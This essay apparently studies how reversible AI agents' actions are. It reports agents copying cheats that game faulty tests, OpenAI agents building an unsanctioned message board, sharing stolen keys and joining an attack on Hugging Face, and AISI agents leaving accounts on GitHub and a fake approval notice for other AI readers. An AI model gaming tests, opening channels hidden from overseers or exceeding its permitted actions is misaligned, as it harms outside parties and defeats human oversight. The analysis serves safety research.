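The approval seems to have mattered as much as the example. Among agents shown no example, 30 of 68 cheated when told in one sentence that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But models varied greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setup.

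Vaid also tested what amounts to a correction, a line in the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent had been penalized. This lowered the share of agents who copied the cheat from 96 to 68 percent. In a separate experiment with the same model, 44 percent cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, so the correction undid only part of the effect, much as in the warehouse studies. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

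One reason may be that a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test. Every honest solution failed, and the record still contained code that passed, even though it had been called unacceptable.

Warnings worked much better before the cheat had been approved. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent if it was already labeled accepted in the record. An operator who discovers a false claim in a shared record therefore has a reason to correct it quickly, at least if other agents are about to approve it.

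Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors and nothing was marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Some agents may have cheated because they saw honest attempts fail, rather than because they copied a cheater. In a related experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty.

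### Deleting instead of correcting

Cheating carried over to new tasks more when agents kept the earlier conversation than when they had only notes from it. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When it came in the same conversation, 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

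These results are encouraging for resets, because ending the conversation removed most of the influence even though the notes survived. An experimenter can't make a person forget a false claim this way. However, the tasks were narrow. Each was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Notes that described the cheat in more detail might influence the next agent more. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that enters a shared memory or a training set would have lasting effects, and whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop other agents from copying it.

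Deletion could in principle remove a belief completely, which a correction often cannot do. If the hall's owner erases the note about the 12th, and nothing else contains the information, the next conversation will start as if the bookshop's agent had never mentioned that date. But the owner first has to know that the note exists and where it came from. Ding and colleagues point out that information from a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. For example, the hall's agent may have combined several notes into a summary of its regular customers, which still lists the bookshop under the 12th after the original note is gone.

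The bookshop cannot search the hall's files, but if it kept a log, it can tell the hall's owner what its agent wrote and when. The owner can then look for entries from that morning and for summaries that the software wrote later. The bookshop can only apologize to the manager, who read the same message.

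## Notes and accounts that later runs found and used

In Vaid's experiments, agents picked up one another's cheating through a shared record that the researcher had set up. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each discovered that agents had set up something similar on their own. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own sandbox. Resetting a sandbox did not remove the notes and accounts its agent had left elsewhere, and other agents found them.

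### A message board in a package store

OpenAI gives each training or testing run its own container. Agents often need extra software, so to avoid having every container download it from the internet, OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial service that stores and supplies software packages. Many containers shared this copy and a login. An agent's files disappeared with its container, but anything it wrote to Artifactory stayed. The contents of Artifactory were therefore outside state, although OpenAI owned this copy and could erase them itself.

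On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another container might have the file, so it left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents exploring the service began to find notes like this one, and over time they added their own requests. By late June, they were also sharing login details and the results of commands they had run.

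Around 26 May, one team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the board. On 27 June, staff investigating a security alert found that agents in ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face intrusion, were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the board or its significance when Artifactory broke down a week later.

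| Date in 2026 | What happened | What a new run could find in Artifactory |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent asks for a missing file | One note |
| Late June | Agents share login details and results | A busy message board |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents makes the service unavailable | Nothing, because the service is down |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a new copy | An empty service |
| 8 July | Agents start a new board | Requests, answers and shared files |
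| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts the agents out | The new board, still in place |
| 19 July | Agents running on another model find keys and code from earlier runs | The board, the keys and the code |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks its agents' access to Artifactory | Nothing |

OpenAI replaced Artifactory because agents had taken control of it. It kept the old storage where agents could not reach it, so new runs could not read the old messages. It also withdrew the shared login and restricted the requests agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July agents found another way to leave messages.

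### What outside investigators found on the second board

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the second board: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents that used the board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

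The counts are fairly reliable. The researchers had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, and they could match 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the transcripts. Their findings about what the agents were thinking are less certain. They had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Those agents made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents had used the board, and the researchers could not rule out that it misled them.

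The agent that started the second board had concluded that its task was impossible. It had seen signs that other agents were using the same service, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The founder did not know that other agents had started a smaller board elsewhere in Artifactory about five hours earlier. Agents had therefore come up with the idea of a board twice within little more than a day of the first runs the researchers examined.

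About ten hours after the founder's first message, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, so it could work longer. It asked the founder for its notes, and the founder posted them. The new agent learned from the notes that it could skip a piece of code the founder had already inspected. It then began assigning work to other agents. Nine of 30 agents that the researchers picked at random had received assignments that traced back to it.

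The notes also passed on a mistaken belief. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the test's secret answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. The founder told its successor so. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI ran no such check, and any agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting its answer. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the grader. Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face hoped to learn about this grader.

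It is unclear how much the board helped the agents with their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones that none could have reached alone, such as learning about how OpenAI scored finished tasks. But by 13 July the agents had not found the general method of cheating they were looking for. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped at the same moment. The researchers suspect that something outside the agents ended these runs, and they do not know what those agents would have submitted. The messages stayed on the board, where the remaining agents could still read them.

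### Messages that an agent did not remember writing

During these tests, containers sometimes reset mid-run. A reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier point but left its messages on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent saw messages it had written and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. The bookshop's agent would be in a similar position if it opened its mailbox after the owner restored the nine o'clock snapshot. Agents on the board also seem to have begun posting backups of their notes so the notes would survive a reset.

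These resets also left gaps in OpenAI's transcripts. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 3 to 4 percent of what these agents did after finding the board is missing. Two of the 100 messages in their random sample came from these gaps, so the board contained evidence of activity that was missing from the transcripts.

Agents told one another about the resets. Some arranged for information to reach the others after their own run had ended, and some risked failing their own task to help the rest.

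Many of the agents that took such risks thought they had little to lose, because they believed their task was impossible or the imagined grader would disqualify them. Others hesitated and still had large budgets, but their peers pressed them to go ahead. The researchers quote agents that described their choice as altruistic, which is relevant to whether a reset can keep an agent from caring about what happens after its run.

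### Why the board came back

After the incident, OpenAI used AI models to review its agents' written reasoning from past training runs. It found that agents often began by writing notes to shared infrastructure as external memory, or to test how a system worked. Some agents that came across these notes inferred that other agents were present and that they could use the service to collaborate.

OpenAI believes this habit came from training its models to collaborate. The models learn to use a tool that lets an agent launch helpers and exchange messages with them, on tasks where collaboration helps. Some agents apparently generalized from this training and improvised their own communication channels when the tool was switched off. In rare cases this happened during training, which then reinforced the behavior.

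OpenAI also measured how often agents communicated without authorization during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the July incident. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing on data that the other agent was not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI plots the serious cases on an enlarged scale, so they were presumably still uncommon at the end of the run. The results depend on an AI model's interpretation of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI took the measurements when it already knew what to look for.

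This helps to explain why agents left messages in a new copy of Artifactory that started empty. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the new board had been in training during the weeks when agents were using the first one. The new copy contained none of the old messages, but the model's weights were stored elsewhere, and OpenAI did not restore them to an earlier version. If training had made the model more likely to look for other agents and write to them, that tendency would have remained on 8 July.

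The circumstances alone might have led agents to build the second board. In July, as in May, agents had tasks they could not finish and a shared service in which they could see signs of one another. The founder of the second board seems to have worked out the idea step by step from what it saw there. Agents also reinvented smaller conventions. Two of them came up with personal mailboxes on the board five hours apart, and Wijk and colleagues think the second did not get the idea from the first. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could give the same tasks to a version of the model from before May and see whether it builds a board as readily, but its report describes no such test.

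Both explanations are probably partly right. OpenAI claims only that training "likely" made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model. Either way, emptying the service did not change the model or the tasks.

### Keys left for a different model

Most exchanges on the second board were between agents running at the same time. Two later episodes are better evidence that something can pass from one set of runs to the next.

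On 13 July, one agent accidentally posed as another on the board and set off an action that nobody wanted. In response, agents began signing their messages digitally so that readers could verify who sent them. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. Wijk and colleagues report that a later set of agents rediscovered the board, adopted the practice from what they found there, and signed many more messages. The researchers did not investigate this later activity because it fell outside the dates they had agreed with OpenAI.

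On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a part of Artifactory readable by anyone with access to the service. The earlier agents had first stolen the key on 13 July. The later agents used what they found to regain control of Artifactory. OpenAI notes that nothing had to keep running on the system in the meantime, because the later agents could create new credentials from the material left behind.

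The later agents ran on a different model from the agents that had stolen the key, but they could still use what those agents had left. Wiping Artifactory again between 13 and 19 July would have prevented this if no copy of the key survived elsewhere, but wiping every container in that period would not have. Some copies did exist elsewhere. OpenAI found that agents had also sent an Artifactory signing key to an outside site, and Wijk and colleagues found agents exchanging files through outside services and Hugging Face datasets.

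### Accounts left on GitHub

A few days later, AISI ran a test in which every agent had open internet access and had to break into a simulated company network. AISI launched 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

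In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. In another case, an agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and other materials, and AISI reports that later agents found and used them.

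iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) adds that a Mythos 5 agent had deliberately put the login details of its GitHub account in a public place for other agents in the test, and had only later written instructions for coordinating. An agent that finds a working account does not have to create its own, so something left by one run made another run's work easier. That is a return path, even if it did not bring any agent closer to solving the challenge.

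According to a secondhand account on the website Noqta, GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token that another agent had left exposed. If so, the other agent was probably running on Mythos 5, a model from a different company, since both of GPT-5.6 Sol's unsanctioned actions came from a single run and Mythos 5 took all the others.

Agents can also leave false notes. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that describes a fake message in the most serious case. The agent disguised the message as an automated notice that the malicious code change had been approved and was waiting to be added to the project, and left it for the next AI agent to read. The intended reader may have been a programmer's AI assistant, not another agent in the test. But a later agent that relies on public notes cannot be sure who wrote them, and neither could the agents on OpenAI's board, where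 anyone could post under any name.

AISI noticed the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Within an hour, it had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Restoring those machines to a saved image would not have removed the accounts, messages and instructions from GitHub.

AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what the agents had left. It told the company what the agents had done, and the two worked together on the removal and on notifying the users the agents had contacted. GitHub also suspended an account that an agent had created, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel*.

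Cleanup was also needed outside GitHub. The agent in the most serious case had sent emails and files to real people, and iTnews reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had registered accounts with six providers of internet addressing and routing services. AISI has contacted other affected parties. An operator in this position has to find every account its agents opened before it can ask the companies to close them.

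### Impossible tasks and missing safeguards

Both organizations were testing agents under conditions that made this behavior more likely. Across many attempts, no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI thinks some of them are impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to join in. An agent that has run out of legitimate ideas has more reason to look for better ones left by others.

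AISI's challenge was also hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. But Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that agents sometimes exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", which suggests granting a wish in a way the wisher did not want. AISI judged that the agents were fundamentally trying to solve the challenge they had been given.

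Both operators had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, because they wanted to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. That result covers only break-ins, and an agent can leave a note for others without breaking into anything. AISI had not told its agents to stay away from outsiders and had nobody watching the test as it ran.

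Timing also limits the evidence, because agents may have been writing to others that were still running. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and many ran for days. AISI says it was testing the agents that collaborated on GitHub simultaneously, although it also writes that "subsequent agents" used what an earlier one had left. A message to an agent that is still working can bring a reply within minutes, so the sender may benefit before its own run ends, which it cannot do by leaving a note for a run next week. The agents on 19 July show that a later run can profit from what earlier agents left, but not that the earlier agents were planning for it.

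Some of the evidence comes from less extreme conditions. The agent that wrote the first note on OpenAI's board was in an ordinary training exercise, not a hacking test, and the note was about a missing protein file. The AI Village's agents relied on their Gmail folders from one session to the next, even though no filters had been switched off and none of their tasks were impossible. An agent can leave something for a later run if it can write to a place that the reset does not restore and the later run can read.

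Such boards may be fairly common. Several researchers at OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the July incident had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. AISI found its own case only because one agent's traffic looked unusual, and has since scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behavior, according to iTnews.

### Emptying a store that agents can fill again

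OpenAI could erase its agents' messages without outside help, and did so within two days of the outage. The new copy of Artifactory then stayed free of messages for about two and a half days, though OpenAI had paused its hacking tests for part of that time. AISI could stop its agents within an hour but could not erase what they had left. AISI had ended the test, so nobody knows whether its agents would have built something new on GitHub after a cleanup.

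If OpenAI's agents had built their board on GitHub, OpenAI would have needed another company's help on 6 July and again two weeks later. It would also have had to explain which of the many files on a public site were messages between agents. Most of these messages are hard for an outsider to recognize. The files on OpenAI's board, for example, were split into more than a million fragments.

In late July, besides emptying the store, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment where its agents run and initially cut off all their outgoing network access. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the work, along with the models derived from it.

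## Which effects can be repaired, by whom and for how long

OpenAI could empty its own package store, but AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had left on GitHub's platform. The table below compares eight kinds of effect, assuming that the other party is outside the operator's organization. In the last column, "documented" means that a later session or run demonstrably used what an earlier one had left.

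| Effect | Who holds it | Inverse | Who can carry it out | Time window | Can the operator tell it happened? | Return path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Recipient | None after delivery, only a correction | Nobody | At most 30 seconds in Gmail | Yes, from the Sent folder | Documented |
| Public post | Website and readers | Deleting the original | Operator or website | Until someone reads it | Yes, but not who read it | Documented |
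| Payment | Recipient and banks | Returning the money | Recipient, bank or court | Seconds to months | Yes, from the bank statement | Possible |
| Altered record | The other organization | Restoring the old value | That organization | While it has a good backup | Only from the agent's logs | Possible |
| Copied data | Everyone with a copy | None that anyone can verify | Each holder of a copy | Until someone copies it again | Only from logs | Documented |
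| Human belief | The person | None | Nobody | None | Rarely | Possible |
| Another agent's memory | That agent's operator | Deleting the note and anything derived from it | That operator | While the note is traceable | Rarely | Possible |
| Account left behind | The service | Closing it | Operator with the password, or the service | Until someone else uses it | Only from logs | Documented |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the operator must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

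Most of the effects in the table fail the authority condition. The operator can repair only posts and accounts without outside help, and only with the login. If the agent chose the password and saved it in a file, the reset erases the password, and the operator has to ask the website for help as any member of the public would.

Effects stay repairable for different lengths of time because the conditions for repair lapse at different speeds. A company can restore an old record for as long as it keeps the backup, but a stranger can read a public post almost immediately, before anyone deletes it. An operator who discovers in the morning what an agent did overnight can still dispute card charges, but any instant payments are final and people have probably read the posts.

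Restoring a record also does not erase what people learned from the altered version. Suppose an agent lists a €30 book at €3 in a wholesaler's catalogue. The wholesaler can correct the price in a minute, but customers who saw the lower price may feel cheated by the higher one.

Restoring the old state can also erase other people's later work, as with the midnight backup of the customer database. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with Git, a program that tracks versions of code. An agent saved a mistaken version, and then a colleague saved a newer one. The usual command for undoing the latest version removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place. In a similar test with a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also erased a row that somebody had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that only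 compared it with the starting state would have reported success.

### A trip that fails at the third booking

When an effect has no inverse, the operator can only compensate for it. The idea of compensation comes from database research. A program that works on a database for a long time can delay others by locking the data it uses. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a job into a sequence of shorter transactions, called a saga, so that other work can run between them. The database system ensures that either every transaction in the saga succeeds or compensating transactions run "to amend a partial execution".

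Amending an effect is weaker than undoing it. When an ordinary database transaction fails, it normally leaves no changes behind, because the system hides them from other users until the transaction finishes. In a saga, other users can see each step as soon as it is complete and may act on it before a later step fails.

Suppose the bookshop's agent arranges travel for the visiting author. It books a flight for €240 and a village hotel for €180, and then finds that the rental company has no cars left. The agent works backwards through what it has booked:

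| Step | Shop's total spending | New message to the author |
|---|---|---|
| Book the flight | €240 | Flight confirmation |
| Book the hotel | €420 | Hotel confirmation |
| Try to book a car, and fail | €420 | None |
| Cancel the hotel for a full refund | €240 | Hotel cancellation |
| Cancel the flight for a €60 fee | €60 | Flight cancellation |

The saga has worked as designed, and the agent again has no bookings, but the shop has lost €60. The author has received four emails and may wonder whether the reading is still on. The hotel may have turned away another guest while it held the room, and the same flight may cost more when the agent tries to book it again.

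A compensating action can also fail. If the hotel's website is down, the agent has to keep trying until the free cancellation period ends. If a second agent has meanwhile booked a taxi to meet the flight, somebody has to cancel the taxi too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists this kind of coordination among concurrent agents as an open problem.

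When a user changes their mind partway through a task, the agent might not need to cancel everything. Zhai and colleagues propose that it find the earliest step that conflicts with the new plan and has no exact inverse, keep everything before that step, and undo or compensate for the rest. If the author could stay in the city instead, where she needs no car, the earliest conflict is the village hotel. The agent would cancel only the hotel and keep the flight, which saves the €60.

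In Zhai and colleagues' tests with simulated tools, this rule produced results about as good as starting over and discarded less than a tenth as many completed steps. It depends on correctly judging which steps conflict, and their system uses a language model to make that judgment.

A compensating action also needs the right details, such as a booking number. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM, an earlier system that applied sagas to agents, for prompting a model to find these details, because the model might make them up.

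Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs fresh permission to compensate. In Tallam's design, a rule that allows an action under some condition also allows the agent to compensate for that action if the condition later stops being true. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, treats any compensation as a separate operation that needs its own authorization. Tallam's approach is faster, which helps when a cancellation deadline is approaching. Separate authorization is safer because compensating is another action in the outside world and can itself go wrong, for example if the agent refunds the wrong customer.

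Few works include any rollback mechanism. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 and found 27 that do, but these cover three different abilities: reverting a fact in an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an external effect that has already happened, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think 27 almost certainly overstates how many works can undo external effects. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes. The survey is incomplete, but its searches deliberately favored topics such as rollback, so an ordinary sample of the field would probably have contained a smaller share of works with such mechanisms.

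### Sorting actions before an agent takes them

Several schemes from 2026 are designed to determine in advance what kind of repair would be possible, so that an agent can stop or ask before doing something permanent. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes and calculate a reversibility ratio for each task, the share of available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. If an agent has 20 tools and one sends irrevocable payments, the ratio can still be 0.95, so it is a poor measure of how much damage the agent could do.

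Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). Their most useful addition is R3, which covers repairs that need a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. R3 would include an organization restoring its own database after someone else's agent has altered it.

They applied the classes to 536 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Their draft list has 203 tools that change something, and 115 of these are in R4. These classifications are judgments about what the tools can do and don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions.

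Sufi then reviewed a sample of the list, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 put the tool in a less reversible class, and six put it in a more reversible one. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft listed as exactly restorable, but the review gave that rating to only two tools. The differences partly reflected assumptions about whether outsiders would notice a change and who would have to repair it. If the people who designed the classes cannot apply them consistently, other organizations will probably struggle too.

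The same action can also fall into different classes on different computers. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsent text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a box that allows formatting did not come back in any of the three.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a reversibility score from 0 to 1 instead of sorting actions into classes. An action with an exact inverse scores close to 1, and one with a cancellation fee scores less. An action that irreversibly uses something up or has an external side effect scores 0. A sequence of steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the tested version refuses anything below 0.8. In simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, POLAR improved the average task score in eight of 18 combinations of model and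 company.

POLAR did badly in the shop, where it most often refused returns, exchanges and cancellations of pending orders. It refused them because they have external side effects. But a customer who returns a parcel or cancels an order is trying to undo an earlier purchase. A compensating action often cannot itself be undone, so a system that permits only reversible actions can prevent the repairs it is supposed to make possible.

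### The case of an unread email

The schemes broadly agree about reading a file or cancelling a ticket for a fee, but not about an email:

| | Zhai and colleagues | Waghmare and Sufi | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside change | Idempotent | R0 | Not scored |
| Exact inverse | Reversible | R1 | Close to 1 |
| Known repair at a limited cost | Compensable | R2 | Between 0 and 1 |
| Repair needs other people or unlimited effort | No separate class | R3 | No separate grade |
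| No repair | Irreversible | R4 | 0 |
| **Email delivered to an outsider, still unread** | **Compensable** | **R4** | **0** |

The zero for the email is an inference from POLAR's rule about external side effects.

If a guest has not yet read the bookshop's invitation with the wrong date, the owner can compensate under Zhai and colleagues' scheme by sending a correction. A guest who opens both messages together loses a few seconds to the mistake. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for agents that operate ordinary apps, and it also treats a wrong notification as something a cancellation message can offset.

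Waghmare and Sufi classify any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if someone can later delete the message. Tallam likewise cites a sent email as an example of an effect nobody can compensate for.

This disagreement is partly about which question to ask. Zhai and colleagues ask whether the owner can reach an outcome she would accept, while Waghmare and Sufi ask whether an outsider now has something the owner cannot take back. The answer to both can be yes for the same email.

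Timing explains some of the rest. An agent has to classify an email before sending it, when nobody knows whether the guest will read a correction before the invitation. Assuming the worst is sensible when deciding whether a human should approve the message. An hour after the email is sent, the owner has to decide whether to send a correction or phone the guest. That depends on whether the guest has read the invitation, which the owner usually cannot tell.

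Microsoft's recall feature may make the email exactly reversible for a while if the recipient works for the same organization. By default, the feature accepts messages up to 365 days old and does not alert the recipient, according to Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall*. A colleague who has not opened the message may never learn that it existed. So the email can change class when someone reads it, when it turns a year old, or when an administrator changes a setting.

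Waghmare and Sufi's rule has an awkward exception for notifications that a system sends as a side effect of another change. An automatic notice about a calendar entry gets the same class as the change to the calendar, which may be easy to reverse. A guest could therefore read the same wrong date in two messages, only one of which counts as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

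### Can anything be undone, and can money make up for the rest?

Someone might object that nothing is strictly reversible, since even restoring a file takes time and electricity. Waghmare and Sufi found that creating and then deleting a table in the database program SQLite can leave an empty internal table behind. Zhai and colleagues exclude used time and computing from their model because no rollback could recover them. If every action leaves some trace, "irreversible" describes all of them and doesn't help in choosing between them.

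A graded notion avoids this problem because it ranks effects by how much the remaining difference matters. An empty internal table harms nobody, a €60 fee is a small loss, and a leaked secret may be a large one. An operator can use this ranking to let an agent edit files freely but still review the emails it sends.

But somebody has to decide which differences are acceptable. Zhai and colleagues use the user's instructions as the standard, and Waghmare and Sufi's R2 allows a limited difference if the person or organization behind the agent accepts it. Neither standard requires the third party to agree. The bookshop's owner may be satisfied once the hall has cancelled her mistaken booking, even though the choir had to pay for another hall.

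A single grade also doesn't show how losses add up. POLAR scores a sequence by its worst step, so a plan with one cancellation fee gets the same score as a plan with 20 identical fees. A grade doesn't measure harm either, and Waghmare and Sufi warn against using their classes to measure it. A typo in a printed newsletter is permanent but does little harm. An agent that wrongly cancels an ambulance can order another immediately, but the second ambulance may arrive too late.

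Money can make up for a loss that is itself a sum of money, such as a duplicate payment or a worker's wages for a cancelled shift. The opposite objection is that this is true of every effect, so effects differ only in how expensive they are to repair. That is less convincing when the operator cannot identify the people affected, as with readers who believed MJ Rathbun's accusations against Scott Shambaugh. Paying Shambaugh would not change those readers' minds, and he might not consider any amount sufficient.

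Compensation can also settle a claim without removing the effect. If OpenAI had given Hugging Face the $100 million worth of computing it asked for, any copies of the test solutions that OpenAI's agents had left on other services would have stayed there until someone deleted them. A later agent that found one could still have used it.

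## Whether resets can keep an agent short-sighted when effects escape

A leftover copy of the test solutions helps any later agent that finds it. Whether the agent that made the copy had a reason to leave it there depends on what that agent wants, and reset-enforced myopia is a plan to ensure that it wants nothing beyond its own episode. The argument for the plan has three premises:

- The agent values only the reward of its current episode.
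- Nothing it does in one episode changes what any other episode can earn.
- Training never credits an action in one episode with reward from another.

Resets are attractive because an operator cannot simply inspect a model to learn what it values. If a reset prevents each episode from affecting later ones, the operator doesn't need to know whether the agent cares about later scores. The premise about training matters at an earlier stage, because it affects which kind of agent the developer gets.

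### The leak between episodes

Local state is the same at the start of every episode, so only the outside state, $O$, can carry anything over. Let $V(O)$ be the reward that an episode can expect if it starts with outside state $O$. The leak is then

$$\text{leak} = \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(O') \mid a] - \min_a \mathbb{E}[V(O') \mid a]$$

where $a$ is a possible course of action in the current episode and $O'$ is the outside state it leaves behind. In words, the leak is the most that one episode's actions can change the expected reward of the next. An invitation that nobody reads changes the outside state permanently but adds nothing to the leak, because the next episode can still expect the same reward.

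A reset removes the motive to prepare for later episodes only if no effects escape it or the agent is indifferent to those that do. Suppose an agent loses 1 point by leaving a note, because writing it takes time away from the task, and the note adds 3 points to the next episode's reward. If the agent gives that reward a weight of $w$, it gains $-1 + 3w$ by leaving the note. A myopic agent, with a weight of zero, loses a point, while an agent with any weight above one third gains.

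The way a developer chooses between agents can favor leaving a note even if no agent intends to help its successors. Suppose a developer compares policies, which are rules for how to act, by their total reward over ten episodes. A policy of always leaving a note loses 1 point in each episode and gains 3 points in each of the nine that begin with a note, so it beats a policy of never leaving notes by 27 − 10 = 17 points. Over $n$ episodes the difference is $3(n-1) - n = 2n - 3$, so leaving notes wins whenever the developer totals reward over two or more episodes.

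A note can also benefit its sender before the episode ends. If a concurrent run has a one-half chance of replying in time with something worth 3 points, the note gains the sender half a point on average.

| Rewards that count | Calculation | Gain from leaving notes |
|---|---|---|
| This episode's only | −1 | −1 |
| Two episodes' total | 3 − 2 | +1 |
| Ten episodes' total | 27 − 10 | +17 |
| This episode's only, but a parallel run may reply | −1 + ½ × 3 | +0.5 |

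Writing a real note often loses an agent far fewer points than this. If it loses 0.05 points, a 2 percent chance of a reply worth 3 points is enough to justify the note. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes the reasoning behind the first note that an agent left in the company's package store in May. The agent considered asking whether anyone had the missing file, added "but likely no", and left the note anyway.

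### What the notes were worth in July

The premise that no episode affects another was false in at least the environments where the summer 2026 cases happened. Later agents used keys, code and accounts that earlier ones had left behind. OpenAI writes that its agents' message board let them pool work and computing power across separate evaluations.

However, the leak is a difference in reward, and agents that can do more don't necessarily score higher. According to OpenAI, the agents did all of this "for no improvement on evaluation score". Most agents on the board already had the correct answer but held it back because they wrongly believed OpenAI had implemented a check.

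The leak could still have been above zero, because it depends on what one episode could do for the next, not on what it did. Suppose an agent with an impossible task would have scored 0 by itself. A note with the method for producing the answer and advice to submit it at once would have raised its score to 1. The notes that agents actually left contained the method and a warning not to use it, so the score stayed at 0, but the leak in this example is still 1.

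An agent's motive depends on what it expects, which may differ from what happens. The July agents worked for days in the hope of a benefit that never came. An operator who has closed every return path would therefore also have to convince the agent that none remain open. Boxed myopic AI has the same requirement, since its agent has to learn that plans for the outside world are useless.

### Learners that prepared for a future they were not rewarded for

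In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning algorithms that should ignore the future actually do. Their motivating example was a news service that recommends articles and scores better when it correctly predicts what users will click. The service can raise its score by learning to predict better or by changing its users, for example by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not.

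One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Here the learner plays each round against its own previous choice:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | +½ | 0 |

Cooperating loses half a point in the current round but adds one point to the next. A learner that always cooperates settles at 0 points per round, compared with −½ for one that always defects. But Krueger and colleagues trained the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, and a myopic learner should defect.

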